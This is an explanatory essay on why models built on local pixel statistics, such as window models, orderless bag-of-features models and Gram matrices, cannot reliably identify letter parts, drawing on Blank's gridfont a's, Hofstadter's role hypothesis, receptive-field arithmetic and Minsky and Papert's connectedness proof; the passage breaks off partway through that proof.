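# Why models of local pixel statistics fail to identify the parts of letters and objects

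## What is a letter-part analogy?

A letter-part analogy is a visual puzzle made from two copies of one letter in different styles. Someone marks a part of the first letter, such as the overhang at the top of a lower-case a, and the solver must find the corresponding part of the second. In his doctoral dissertation, *Learning to See Analogies*, Blank (1997) posed the puzzle to Analogator, a neural network program intended to learn to make analogies from examples. The puzzle is also a small, fully specified case of the general problem of whether a vision system can find the parts of a figure by inspecting its pixels a few at a time.

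Blank made the case with two pairs of a's, each drawn as black squares on a white grid. In the first pair, a hand points to a part of the left-hand letter that Blank shaded grey. The top of the right-hand letter is an upside-down V, and Blank expected most people to choose that V as the matching part. The question is the same for the second pair, but the top of the right-hand letter is much higher. The squares that formed the V in the first pair are unchanged in the taller letter, but they now sit below the new top and belong to the lower, rounded part of the a.

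From this, Blank concluded that matching parts "cannot be determined by local properties of a small set of pixels" and depend on relationships across the whole letter. He added in a caption that a model based purely on "pixel statistics" would have trouble identifying the parts. This claim is an aside in a dissertation about analogy, and Blank supported it with an illustration rather than a formal argument. But it covers a whole class of models and is precise enough to test once its terms are clear.

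### Where the problem came from

The letters came from the research group of Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University. According to the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *Letter Spirit* page, the group's Letter Spirit project aimed to write a program that infers the style of a few letters and completes the alphabet in that style. To keep the problem small, the group worked with gridfonts, alphabets whose letters consist only of short line segments on a fixed grid. According to Indiana University Bloomington's page on gridfonts, the grid is three points wide and seven high, and a segment may run horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees. The letters therefore have no curves, serifs or varying stroke widths. Hofstadter drew most of the fonts himself in 1984.

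Blank used only the letter a. He started with 286 fonts, dropped duplicates and a few letters that he judged too complex, and kept 229. The original grid allows 56 segments. Blank redrew every letter on a grid of 9 by 25 squares, with five squares to a segment, so that touching segments share a square. He rejected the simplest encoding, which would have given a network one input per segment, because two segments that meet at a corner would then have no input in common.

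Blank then divided each a by hand into two parts. The brim, named after the brim of a hat, is the overhang down to where the round area normally begins. The body is everything else. A square where the two touch counts as both, and when he could not tell where the brim stopped, he picked a spot arbitrarily. The "correct" answers are therefore one person's labels, and a few squares near the joins could reasonably have been labeled differently. The argument from the two a's does not depend on those squares, because whole strokes switch between brim and body.

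Blank (1996), in *Implicit Analogy-Making*, traced the form of the question to a task that Hofstadter and Robert French had devised for a program called Tabletop. An experimenter points to an object in one scene and says "Do this!", and the subject has to point to the "same" thing in another scene. Because the subject answers by pointing, nobody has to specify in advance which objects and relations the subject should represent internally. The letter version uses the same pointing task with parts of an *a* instead of objects.

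### Pixels, patches, parts and roles

A pixel is the smallest cell of a digital image. It holds a colour in a photograph, but is only on or off in Blank's letters. A patch is a small square cut from an image, such as a block of three by three pixels. A local pixel statistic is any quantity computed from single pixels or small neighbourhoods. Examples include how often a given pixel is on across all 229 letters and how many times a particular patch, such as a corner or a short diagonal, occurs within one letter.

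A part is a set of pixels or strokes that forms one component of a figure, and its role is its function within the whole. The brim of one "a" may be a flat bar and the brim of another a sharp V, yet both fill the same role. Hofstadter's group based a theory of letters on this idea. Global structure, or configuration, is the arrangement of parts across the figure, such as which part is on top, which encloses a space, and which parts join. A letter-part analogy asks for the pixels that fill a given role, so the answer may differ in both shape and position from the part marked in the first letter.

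### Three claims in one remark

Blank's remark combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The weakest is that a pixel's position does not determine which part it belongs to. Two of Blank's test letters show this more clearly than his opening figures do. Both are the same blocky a, but one sits four rows lower on the grid, so a horizontal bar crosses the same row in both letters. This bar is the top of the body in the higter letter and the brim in the lower one. Only its right-hand end is ambiguous, because brim and body touch there in the higher letter. A model that stores whether each square of the grid more often belonged to a brim or to a body may label many letters correctly, but it would label the shared squares of this bar the same way in both letters, so it must be wrong about at least one.

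A stronger claim is that a small neighbourhood does not determine the part either. In both letters, the seven-by-seven-pixel patch centred on the middle of the shared bar contains only a horizontal line with white above and below. Any rule that receives only this patch must give the same answer for both letters, so it must be wrong for one of them. Adding the patch's position on the grid does not help, because that is also the same. A nine-by-nine patch does differ between the letters, because it includes the brim along its upper edge in the higter letter and the top of the body along its lower edge in the lower one. Blank's argument therefore depends heavily on how small a "small set of pixels" has to be, which in turn depends on the size of the figure.

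The boldest claim is the prediction that a trained network relying on such cues will make mistakes on new letters. Pairs of drawings cannot establish this, because a network might use the whole letter, or it might rely on local cues and still do well if the new letters closely resemble the ones it was trained on. Only experiments with trained networks can settle which happens, and interpreting them takes some knowledge of how training and testing work.

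### How a network learns and how researchers test it

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes a result on to further units. In supervised training, the researcher supplies example inputs and the desired outputs. For a letter-part problem, the input includes the pixels of a letter, and the desired output is the pixels that belong to the brim or to the body. The network produces an output, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and small adjustments to the weights reduce that error. After many repetitions, the outputs on the training examples come close to the desired ones.

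A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so good performance on them proves little. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure how well the network does on those. Usually they split one collection at random, so the test examples are new but of the same kind as the training examples. A more demanding test deliberately changes the conditions, for instance by moving, resizing or redrawing the objects.

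A network can pass one of these two kinds of test and fail the other. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the link between object and location, it did no better than chance, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar tests but fails when conditions change.

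A model could separate the star pictures from the moon pictures by location, by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules fit the training pictures equally well, and people prefer shape only because of what they already know about stars and moons. Location is also a useful cue for Blank's a's. He observed that they were rigidly positioned on the grid, so a pixel's location predicts its part fairly well for most of them, though not for a pair like the two blocky letters. Models often learn rules of this kind in training.

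### Convolutional networks, receptive fields and vision transformers

The star and moon network was fully connected, so every unit in one layer received input from every unit in the layer before. Each location on the image had its own weights, which made a rule about location easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut. Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three, that responds strongly to one local pattern, such as an edge. The first layer records where each pattern occurs in the image, and each later layer detects patterns in the output of the layer before. A star therefore produces the same responses wherever it appears, only shifted.

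Small filters have a cost. *Transformers*, a chapter of a textbook on computer vision, illustrates it with a row of inputs and a network of two layers whose filters each span three positions. No unit in this network has a connection to both the first input and the seventh, so the network has no means of comparing them. The region of the image that can influence a unit is the unit's receptive field, and its width follows from a short formula. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), an article in the online journal Distill, derives it for a plain stack of layers:

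r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Here k is the width of a layer's filter and s is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Two layers with filters of width three and a stride of one give r = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is too narrow to span seven inputs. Adding a third such layer raises r to 7. Giving the first of the two layers a stride of two also raises r to 7, because the inputs to every later filter are then spaced twice as far apart in the original input.

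For the pair of blocky a's, the formula gives the unit at the middle of the shared bar a receptive field of seven by seven pixels after three such layers with a stride of one. Its response is therefore identical in the two letters, whatever the weights are. After four layers the field is nine by nine and the responses can differ. After six, it spans all thirteen rows of either letter. A wide receptive field allows distant pixels to influence a unit's response, but training determines whether they do. A deep network whose units could draw on a whole image may still respond mainly to small patches of it.

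Vision transformers remove the restriction. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turned each patch into a list of numbers. At that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. In an operation called self-attention, the network compares each pair of patches to compute a weight, then updates each patch with a weighted sum of information from all of them. The weights depend on the content of the image, so the same network can link different regions in different pictures. Two patches at opposite corners can exchange information in the first layer.

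Attention by itself treats the patches as an unordered set, as *Transformers* points out. To keep track of the arrangement, Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a position embedding to each patch, a further list of numbers that identifies its place in the sequence. Before training, these embeddings contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from examples, which takes a great deal of data. Transformers trained on 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. They matched or overtook those networks only with training sets of 14 million to 300 million images.

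## What makes a stroke the same part in two letters?

Two strokes can both be the overhang of an *a* without sharing a shape or a position, so something else must make them the same part. In the role hypothesis, Hofstadter's group proposed that a letter category is a set of roles and the relations between them, and that a stroke counts as a given part because it fills a given role. The idea grew out of a dispute over whether a finite list of measurements could describe every possible letter A.

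### Hofstadter's reply to Knuth

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote Metafont, a program that draws typefaces from numerical parameters such as the width of a serif or the height of a crossbar. To demonstrate it, he printed Psalm 23 while changing 28 parameters gradually from one character to the next, so that the text began in an old-fashioned face with serifs and ended in a modern one without them. In a 1982 article, Knuth mentioned in passing a font a quarter of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica. In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, Hofstadter (1982) took the remark to imply that one program with a finite number of adjustable parameters could produce every A. He doubted that Knuth believed this, and he argued that no such program exists.

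Such a program would have to be complete (some setting of its parameters produces any given A) and consistent (no setting produces anything else). Either property is easy to get without the other. A program with a single parameter can draw infinitely many A's and nothing else, but it won't draw every A. A program that prints every possible grid of black and white pixels will eventually print every A, along with every other image that fits on the grid. The hard part is writing a filter that keeps all the A's and rejects everything else.

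Blending two typefaces also requires common parameters for their letters. Each feature of the Baskerville *a* must have a counterpart in the Helvetica *a*, and every setting in between must also give an *a*. Hofstadter thought that a patient designer might manage this for two typefaces that are not radically different. But if a program can blend any two typefaces, he argued, then all typefaces must share one universal set of parameters, just as all people must have the same number of legs if any two people do. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a person has only one number of legs, whereas a designer could describe Helvetica with one set of parameters to blend it with Baskerville and a different set to blend it with a third typeface.

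The conclusion holds without that step, because Hofstadter also argued directly against the universal set. He printed 56 capital A's from a catalogue and asked what they had in common. An A may have no crossbar, or two or three. The A of a typeface called Stop seems to break both of the rules people often suggest, that every A is closed at the top and open at the bottom. If a fixed questionnaire includes the width of the crossbar, it can't be completed for a letter without one. Designers can add parameters after seeing an unforeseen letter, as they could to make a program for Helvetica produce the typeface Shatter. But nobody would have thought of those parameters beforehand, and people keep inventing new variations.

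Hofstadter compared letter categories to what logicians call productive sets. No mechanical procedure can list all the members of such a set without also listing some non-members, although increasingly complex procedures can come closer. He called the comparison a metaphor and did not claim to have proved it.

A set of parameters can be useful without being complete. A publisher, for example, needs some good typefaces, not every possible one. Hofstadter largely granted this objection. He accepted that better programs could approximate a category ever more closely, and he thought a computer could one day design typefaces with a taste of its own. His argument predicts that a model of pixel statistics based on fixed measurements will always fail on some letters, probably those in which a familiar part is missing, doubled or in an unusual place. It gives no reason to expect the model to fail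 on most letters.

### Letters as sets of roles

Hofstadter proposed roles as the alternative to parameters. A full list of parameter values is enough to draw a letter, whereas a role is a set of tests for judging a stroke. The stroke need not pass every test, but gets a score. It fills the role well if the score is above a threshold, poorly if it is below, and not at all if it is below a lower cut-off. Knowing that a stroke is a good crossbar therefore does not determine its exact shape. Notes attached to the role record any departure from the norm, such as a slant. The same role can occur in several letters, as the crossbar does in *e*, *f* and *t*.

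Hofstadter compared countries to explain how roles that are combined in one case can be separate in another. London is both the capital of England and its chief commercial city, while in the United States those roles belong to Washington and New York. Someone who asks for the American London has assumed that one city always fills both roles. Likewise, one stroke may fill two roles in one letter, and two strokes may share a role in another.

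In *Letter Perception*, McGraw, Rehling and Goldstone (1994) turned the idea into a hypothesis about how people read. They proposed that the roles and the relations between them together determine whether a figure belongs to a letter category. The relations are needed because good parts don't guarantee a good letter. McGraw and Hofstadter (1996) pointed out in *Emergent Letter Perception* that a figure may have a good post on the left and a good loop on the right and still not look much like a *b* because of how the two interact.

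A letter can have more than one set of roles, which greatly complicates analogies between letter parts. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition describes a *b* either as a post joined at two places to an open bowl or as a post joined at one place to a closed loop. The stretch of the upright that closes off the round area belongs to the post if the bowl is open, but it can belong to the loop if the loop is closed. The group also divides the *a* differently from Blank. It usually splits the letter into a small *c*-shaped curve and a stroke like an umbrella handle that arches over the curve and runs down its right side, whereas Blank assigned most of that right-hand stroke to the body. A stroke belongs to a definite part only after someone has chosen a set of roles. Blank chose the roles by hand, but a program that reads unfamiliar letters has to work them out for each one.

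### How the Letter Spirit recogniser divides a letter

The 21-point Letter Spirit grid has 56 segments, each on or off, so it allows 2⁵⁶ figures, or about 72 quadrillion. A finite list could in principle contain every *a*, so Hofstadter's argument about infinite categories does not strictly apply, but the problem remains hard in practice. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition turned an *e* into a *z* and then into an *a* by changing one segment at a time, and people have drawn hundreds of versions of each letter. The number of segments two figures share is therefore a poor guide to whether they are the same letter.

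McGraw and Hofstadter built a recogniser that returns both the name of a letter and its division into parts. The program runs many small routines called codelets. It chooses each one at random, but gives more weight to those whose likely effect fits the structures it has already built.

The program starts with only local evidence. Codelets deposit imaginary glue where segments meet, usually more at a straight junction than at an angle. The program then "shakes" the figure, which tends to break at the weakly glued joints into chunks of two to four segments. Other codelets label each chunk with simple properties, each with a number for how well it applies. A chunk labeled "left-side", "straight", "skinny" and "tall", for example, tends to activate the role of left-hand post, which occurs in *b*, *h*, *k* and sometimes *l*.

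From then on, roles influence the division into parts. If a chunk activates no role strongly, the program breaks it up and regroups its segments. If a chunk nearly fits a role, the program may add a segment or two from a neighbouring chunk or move some of its segments to another. The filled roles activate the letters that contain them. The program then checks the relations between the roles and reduces the activation of any letter whose roles are badly filled or wrongly arranged. If one letter is clearly the most active, the program returns that letter and the part that fills each role. Otherwise, it usually treats the figure as ambiguous.

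Two joints with the same local pattern can therefore end up on different sides of a boundary. The glue provides a first guess, which the program can change when a different grouping gives a better set of roles. A later version, described by the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, also gradually loosens its criteria if it has found no answer after hundreds of codelets, so that increasingly unusual strokes can fill a role. This version correctly named 93.5% of a large set of test letters, compared with 84.0% for people.

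### How people read gridfont letters

The human figure comes from an experiment in which McGraw and colleagues showed letters one at a time to 35 students and staff at Indiana University, who pressed the key for the letter they saw. All 56 segments were faintly visible on the screen, and thicker lines marked those that belonged to the letter. The researchers stressed accuracy over speed. The set contained 389 fairly normal letters and six complete gridfonts, some of them eccentric. Twenty-one people saw four of the six fonts and the other 14 saw all six, for 17,983 trials in total.

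| Letters | Correct | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.0% | 1.84 s |
| Normal letters | 90.1% | 1.46 s |
| Six gridfonts | 68.7% | 2.80 s |
| Easiest gridfont (Hint Four) | 85.3% | 1.95 s |
| Hardest gridfont (Bowtie) | 52.1% | 3.79 s |

McGraw and colleagues argued that people read some letters more slowly and less accurately because the letters' strokes fill their roles poorly. They rejected a simpler explanation, that difficult letters contain more segments, because the correlation between the number of segments and response time (0.59) was not statistically significant. But a correlation of that size with the reported p-value of 0.16 implies a sample of about seven data points, which is far too few to rule out the simpler explanation.

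The incorrect answers are more informative. Some letters were ambiguous, and people split between two readings, such as *l* and *i* or *v* and *u*, answering in about a second and a half on average. Other letters were strange. Two of them drew 14 different answers each, and people took around seven seconds on average to respond. Across all letters, the number of different answers correlated with response time at 0.85. On the role account, the strokes of an ambiguous letter fill two sets of roles reasonably well, while those of a strange letter fill no set well, so people eventually guess.

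McGraw and colleagues also tested whether a pixel statistic could predict which letters people confuse. For each letter, they calculated how often each of the 56 segments was on, which gave a blurred average letter, and then measured the distances between these averages. The closest pairs included *e* and *s*, *c* and *o*, and *b* and *h*, but people confused these pairs only 0.20%, 0.65% and 1.30% of the time. People confused *u* with *v* 16.3% of the time, which the averages did not predict, and *n* with *r* 4.05% of the time. An *n* and an *r* both have a stem on the left and an arch that leaves it near the top, but they differ in how far the arch comes down. The researchers had predicted that people would confuse *n* with *r* more than *e* with *s*.

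This result counts against one particular statistic, the distance between averages, which gives every segment the same weight. A *b* differs from an *h* mainly in whether the bottom is closed, so a rule that gave heavy weight to the segments along the bottom could separate most *b*s from *h*s. The averages also predicted several common errors, including *g* for *q* (10.95%) and *f* for *t* (5.75%). McGraw and colleagues replied that these letters look alike because they have similar roles. They may be right, but then the role hypothesis can explain errors whether or not the shapes are close, so these errors do little to test it.

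McGraw and Hofstadter summarised a second experiment, in which people judged different ways of dividing a letter into parts. People preferred parts that matched the letter's roles to parts that scored better on general criteria of good grouping, which the psychologist Stephen Palmer had drawn from Gestalt psychology. The preference disappeared when the researchers flipped or inverted the letters so that they no longer looked like letters. Turning a figure over preserves its lengths, angles and junctions, so geometry alone cannot explain why the preference disappeared. People's knowledge of the letter affected where they saw one part end and another begin.

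### The role program and Netrec

The group built a neural network called Netrec as a rival to its own recogniser. *Recognition of Gridletters* (McGraw and Drasin, 1993) describes a network with one input for each of the 56 segments, a hidden layer and one output for each letter of the alphabet. Prasangsit's (1999) summary of the study gives Netrec's accuracy on unfamiliar letters as 70.45%. Dumrec, a conventional program that compares weighted lists of features, reached 74.3%. Adding nine small networks that detected features such as height and the number of stroke ends raised Netrec's score only to 72.84%, although McGraw and Drasin had expected a clear improvement.

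Netrec was especially poor at recognizing *h*, which it usually classified as *b* or *k*. People also confuse *h* with *k*, but they rarely take it for *b*. McGraw's dissertation, *Letter Spirit (part one)* (1995), compared the programs' errors with people's errors on the same letters. The role program's errors strongly and consistently resembled human errors. Netrec's and Dumrec's errors resembled those he had calculated for two simple methods, matching against stored templates and detecting low-level features.

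McGraw and Hofstadter report that, averaged over the letters of the alphabet, the role program was right 76.6% of the time and people 80.1%. The program did better than people on normal letters (93.8% against 85.0%) and worse on the gridfonts (51.4% against 65.4%). The correlation between its pattern of answers and the human pattern was 0.89 overall, 0.95 for normal letters and 0.73 for the gridfonts. These correlations somewhat overstate how closely the program matches people, because they cover all 26 possible answers to each letter, including the correct one. Any two readers who are usually right will therefore correlate highly even if their mistakes differ. The gridfonts, where the correlation was lowest, are the fairer test because mistakes are common there.

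The comparison with Netrec also mixes the effect of using roles with the effect of having them built in. The role program's designers gave it roles and relations, whereas Netrec had to learn everything from a modest number of examples. Netrec's hidden units could combine all 56 segments, so a narrow view of the letter did not hold it back. With enough hidden units, a network of this type can represent any rule for sorting figures on the grid. Netrec's errors therefore show what it learned from those examples but don't settle what a network could learn from more. Netrec also returned only the name of a letter, so it never had to identify which strokes formed which part, a task that Blank later gave to his own network.

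More recent work suggests that people may not need special knowledge of letters to see which ones look alike. *General object based features account for letter perception* compared convolutional networks trained to sort images into 1,000 kinds of object with networks trained to name the 26 letters. The features of the object-trained networks better predicted how similar people found the letters, and extra training on letters did not improve the predictions. This weakens the case that roles explain which whole letters people find similar. It does not address how people divide a letter into parts, where the experiment with inverted letters still supports roles.

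### Local shapes and the style of a font

Small shapes carry a great deal of information about a font. Ueda, Kimura and Uchida (2021), in *Which Parts Determine the Impression of the Font?*, used a standard algorithm to pick out small distinctive regions of letters, such as corners and stroke ends. They trained a network to predict how people describe the font, for example as legible or rough, from an unordered set of these regions. Many impressions depended heavily on particular local shapes, although some depended little on them. *Few-Part-Shot Font Generation* (2025) presents a system that designs a whole font from a few fragments of letters.

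Both results concern style, which Hofstadter's group treated as a separate problem from the identity of a letter. All *a*'s share a letter category, and all the letters of Helvetica share a style. In an early program called DAFFODIL, as the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition describes it, a person divided each letter into a few types of stroke and supplied an ornament for each type. The program replaced every stroke with its ornament to produce a new alphabet. These local shapes determined the style, but the program could place them only because a person had already divided up the letters. A system that builds a font from fragments likewise needs information about how the strokes of each letter fit together, which a few corners and stroke ends do not contain.

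A local shape is most useful for identifying a font when it recurs throughout the alphabet. If the same rounded end appears on posts, tails, brims and bodies, it reveals the font but not the role of the stroke it belongs to. Some shapes give partial information about both, such as a serif that marks the end of a stem. But the bar shared by Blank's two blocky *a*'s fills a different role in each, even though the letters have exactly the same style.

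## Can local pixel statistics identify a part in principle?

No model that receives only a small window around each pixel can correctly identify the parts of both of Blank's blocky *a*'s, even if it also receives the window's position. The argument extends to windows of any fixed size and to some models that summarise the whole image, but not to networks that combine information from distant parts of the image. Those networks can represent the right answer, though they may not learn it in training.

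### Position lookups, window models and orderless models

Let x be a black-and-white image and p a pixel position in it. The window W(x, p) of radius r is the square of 2r + 1 by 2r + 1 pixels centered on p, so a radius of 2 gives a five-by-five window. The task is to label each black pixel as brim or body.

The simplest model is a position lookup, which stores one label for each place on the grid and ignores the rest of the image:

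label(p) = f(p)

A window model applies the same rule to the pixels around p, wherever p is:

label(p) = f(W(x, p))

A position-aware window model, f(p, W(x, p)), uses both the position and the window. In all these formulas f can be any function, so a proof that covers them applies to a large neural network as well as to a short lookup table.

An orderless model describes the whole image by adding up descriptions of its patches:

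output = g( Σ φ(W(x, q)) ), with the sum running over all positions q

Here φ turns each patch into a list of numbers, and g turns the sum of these lists into an answer. If φ has one entry for every possible patch, the sum counts how often each patch occurs. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so the sum doesn't record where any patch was. A model of this kind is called a bag-of-features model because it treats the patches as if they were loose in a bag.

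A well-known orderless statistic comes from texture synthesis, the task of generating new images with the same texture as a sample. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, passed a sample image through VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. If Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k in some layer, the Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

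Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

An entry of the Gram matrix is large when filters i and j respond strongly at the same positions, wherever those positions are. If one filter detects horizontal lines and another detects vertical lines, their entry is large for an image full of corners and doesn't change when the corners move. The Gram matrix is the special case of the orderless formula where φ multiplies the responses of each pair of filters at one position.

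To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of the sample. For many natural textures, the results were almost indistinguishable from the original. For a photograph of objects, the method preserved small regions but scrambled their arrangement. The preserved regions grew when the researchers matched higher layers, whose units have larger receptive fields. The method also had trouble with very regular textures such as brick walls, and *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) reports that it failed to reproduce non-local structure. Adding correlations between responses at different positions solved the problem, because these correlations capture how far apart features are.

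### Two letters with the same window

A slightly smaller version of Blank's two blocky *a*'s is easy to check by hand. Both letters have three horizontal bars, each seven pixels wide, with vertical strokes only at the ends of the bars.

```
row   letter 1   letter 2
 1    #######    .......
 2    ......#    .......
 3    ......#    .......
 4    ......#    .......
 5    #######    #######
 6    #.....#    ......#
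 7    #.....#    ......#
 8    #.....#    ......#
 9    #######    #######
10    .......    #.....#
11    .......    #.....#
12    .......    #.....#
13    .......    #######
```

The bar in row 5 belongs to the body in letter 1, where it is the top of the bowl, but in letter 2 it is the overhang, or brim. Its middle pixel is at row 5, column 4 in both letters, and the five-by-five window around that pixel contains only a horizontal line on white. As with Blank's originals, a position-aware window model of radius 2 must therefore mislabel this pixel in one of the letters. If the two letters are equally common, the model labels the pixel correctly at most half the time. More training examples or a larger network with the same window would not help.

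An orderless summary of the whole image does not help either. Letter 2 is letter 1 moved down four rows, so if both have enough white around them, they contain the same patches in the same numbers, whatever the patch size. Even a model given the pixel's position, the window around it and a complete count of the patches in the image would receive the same input for both letters.

The white margin matters in real networks because the statistics could reveal the position of a letter close to the border. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box in the bottom left corner of one sample reappeared near the bottom left of the generated textures, although a Gram matrix stores no positions. They found that some feature maps responded strongly only along the edges of the image, and suggested that the zeros VGG-19 adds around the border might be the cause.

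The example works for any fixed radius r if the letters are large enough. A window centred on the middle of a bar contains neither end if the bar is at least 2r + 3 pixels wide, and it contains no part of the neighbouring bars if they are more than r rows away. A 25-by-25 window has a radius of 12, so it fails on letters with bars 27 pixels wide and 13 rows apart. Shrinking the letters first would solve the problem, but each pixel of the smaller image would combine several pixels of the original, so the window would cover more of the letter.

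### How far junctions help

Junctions are local patterns, and they often show which part a stroke belongs to. In letter 1, the right-hand end of the bar in row 5 is a junction with a stroke continuing upwards, while in letter 2 it is a corner with nothing above it. Any window that includes this end of the bar is enough to tell the two letters apart.

Counting pixels shows how much this helps. Each letter has 30 black pixels, 10 in the brim and 20 in the body, counting the square where they meet as body. The table gives the fewest errors any rule could make on the 60 black pixels of the two letters.

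| Information about each pixel | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|
| Position | 10 |
| Five-by-five window | 6 |
| Position and five-by-five window | 2 |
| Seven-by-seven window | 0 |

The position lookup does worst because every brim pixel of letter 2 coincides with a body pixel of letter 1. The five-by-five window fails only on straight stretches of stroke that look the same in the brim and the body. Adding position to the window leaves errors only in the middle of the shared bar and the middle of the right-hand stroke below it.

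A model can therefore label 97% of these pixels correctly without any information about the whole letter, and an average over pixels would make its two failures look trivial. But these letters are tiny. In larger letters, with the same window, most pixels would lie in the middle of a straight stroke, far from any junction. Junctions can also mislead. If the overhang of an *a* sat above the bowl without touching it, the bowl would have a plain corner at its top right, like the corner of the brim in letter 2. A rule that treats this corner as a sign of a brim works only for letters whose parts are joined in the usual way.

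### Few pixels or nearby pixels

Blank's "small set of pixels" could mean a few pixels or pixels that are close together. If the pixels can be far apart, two are enough to label the shared bar. They are the pixel being labeled and the pixel at row 4, column 7, which is black only in letter 1.

According to a theorem by Yellott, stated in *Multi-spectral Image Panchromatic Sharpening, Outcome and Process Quality Assessment Protocol* (2017), the third-order statistics of a finite greyscale image determine the whole image, except for its position on the plane. For a black-and-white image, these statistics are counts of how many times the three corners of each possible triangle all fall on black pixels. Counts for pairs of pixels are not enough, because two sets of points can have identical pair counts even if neither is a shifted or mirrored copy of the other, as Keleti and Kolountzakis point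 out in *On the determination of sets by their triple correlation* (2006).

So a model that examines only three pixels at a time could still have enough information to reconstruct any letter, as long as the pixels can be any distance apart. These statistics still can't separate letters 1 and 2 as whole images, because one is a shifted copy of the other. But they show that limiting the distance between pixels is much more damaging than limiting their number, so Blank's claim is safest when "local" means close together.

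### How repeated local steps reach further

A convolutional network can get the middle pixel right without using a large filter. By the receptive-field formula, a stack of L layers with three-by-three filters and a stride of one is a window model of radius L. Two layers must therefore fail on one of the letters, but three can succeed as follows:

1. In the first layer, the unit at row 5, column 6 responds if the pixel diagonally above it to the right is black.
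2. In the second layer, the unit at column 5 copies the response of its right-hand neighbour.
3. In the third layer, the unit at column 4 does the same.

The unit at the middle of the bar is now on for letter 1 and off for letter 2. Each copying step is the same, so a network could also apply a single layer repeatedly. For a bar w pixels wide, where w is odd, the information reaches the middle after (w − 1)/2 steps. Each step uses only adjacent pixels, but the final response depends on a pixel well outside the original window. A program that corrected doubtful labels by copying the labels of neighbouring pixels would widen its window in the same way.

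Networks for photographs shrink the image between layers, which makes their receptive fields grow faster. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers with three-by-three filters and halves the resolution five times. By the formula, its units have a receptive field 124 pixels wide after the fourth halving and 268 pixels wide after the fifth.

Gatys and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of the last of these layers. Its five best guesses included the correct name 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The researchers concluded that information about an object's identity is available independently of spatial information. But the test images were only 224 pixels wide, so a single unit in that layer could already respond to the arrangement of a whole object. The Gram matrix could therefore retain the arrangement of parts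 even though it discards the units' positions. A fair test of small patches has to limit the receptive field itself, as the later networks called BagNets do.

### Rebuilding an image from its patches

Overlapping patches raise a more serious problem for the claim that orderless models ignore arrangement. Two neighbouring patches share most of their pixels, so it may be possible to fit them back together like pieces of a jigsaw. *Reconstruction of graph colourings* (2023) gives a method for doing this with random images. For an n-by-n grid of random black and white squares, it recovers the image with high probability from the collection of all k-by-k patches if

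k ≥ √(2 log₂ n) + ½ + ε

where ε is any small positive number. The result concerns large grids, but as a rough guide the formula gives a value just under 4.5 for an image 224 pixels wide, so five-by-five patches should be enough. There are about 34 million possible five-by-five patches and only 48,400 places for one in such an image. Most patches therefore occur just once, and their overlaps show how they fit together.

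In principle, an orderless model could count all the patches, use g to reconstruct the image from those counts, and then work out anything about the image. But letters are far from random. They contain long straight strokes and large white areas, so the same patches occur many times and may fit together in several ways.

Two line drawings show that this ambiguity can hide whether a drawing is connected. The first outlines two rectangles, one 20 pixels wide and 30 high, the other 20 wide and 10 high. The second outlines a U, 40 wide and 30 high, with arms 10 pixels wide and a notch 10 deep. Each drawing has eight corners, two facing each way, with 80 pixels of horizontal line and 80 of vertical line. If the rectangles are well apart, a five-by-five patch never contains more than one line or one corner. The two drawings therefore contain the same patches in the same numbers, even though the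 U is one connected line and the rectangles are two. No orderless model with patches of this size can distinguish the connected drawing from the other, whatever φ and g are.

Photographs fall between noise and line drawings. Experiments by Gatys and colleagues suggest that even a very detailed orderless summary can lose a photograph's arrangement. Their fullest model matched about 852,000 numbers, several times as many as the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image, and it still scrambled the photograph. But many of those numbers were redundant, and the generated images matched them only approximately, so the result does not rule out recovering the arrangement from an exact count of patches.

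Practical orderless classifiers also tend to use a very simple g, which adds up the evidence from each patch and picks the category with the highest total. A model like this can't work out how the patches fit together. The reconstruction result limits what anyone can prove about orderless models in general, but it doesn't make the usual ones sensitive to arrangement.

### Minsky and Papert on connectedness

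The best-known theorem about local evidence concerns the perceptron, an early type of neural network. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, defined it as a device that computes many simple functions φᵢ of a figure X, multiplies each by a weight aᵢ, and answers yes if

Σ aᵢφᵢ(X) > θ

for some threshold θ. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each φᵢ depends only on points within a region of fixed maximum width. Unlike an orderless model, it can use a different function and weight at each location, so it does have information about position. Minsky and Papert proved that no such perceptron can determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

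The proof needs only four figures. In one suitable set, each figure has three long horizontal bars, one above the other. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar.

- If both strokes go to the top bar, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is disconnected.
- If only the left stroke moves to the bottom bar, the figure is connected.
- If only the right stroke moves to the bottom bar, the figure is connected.
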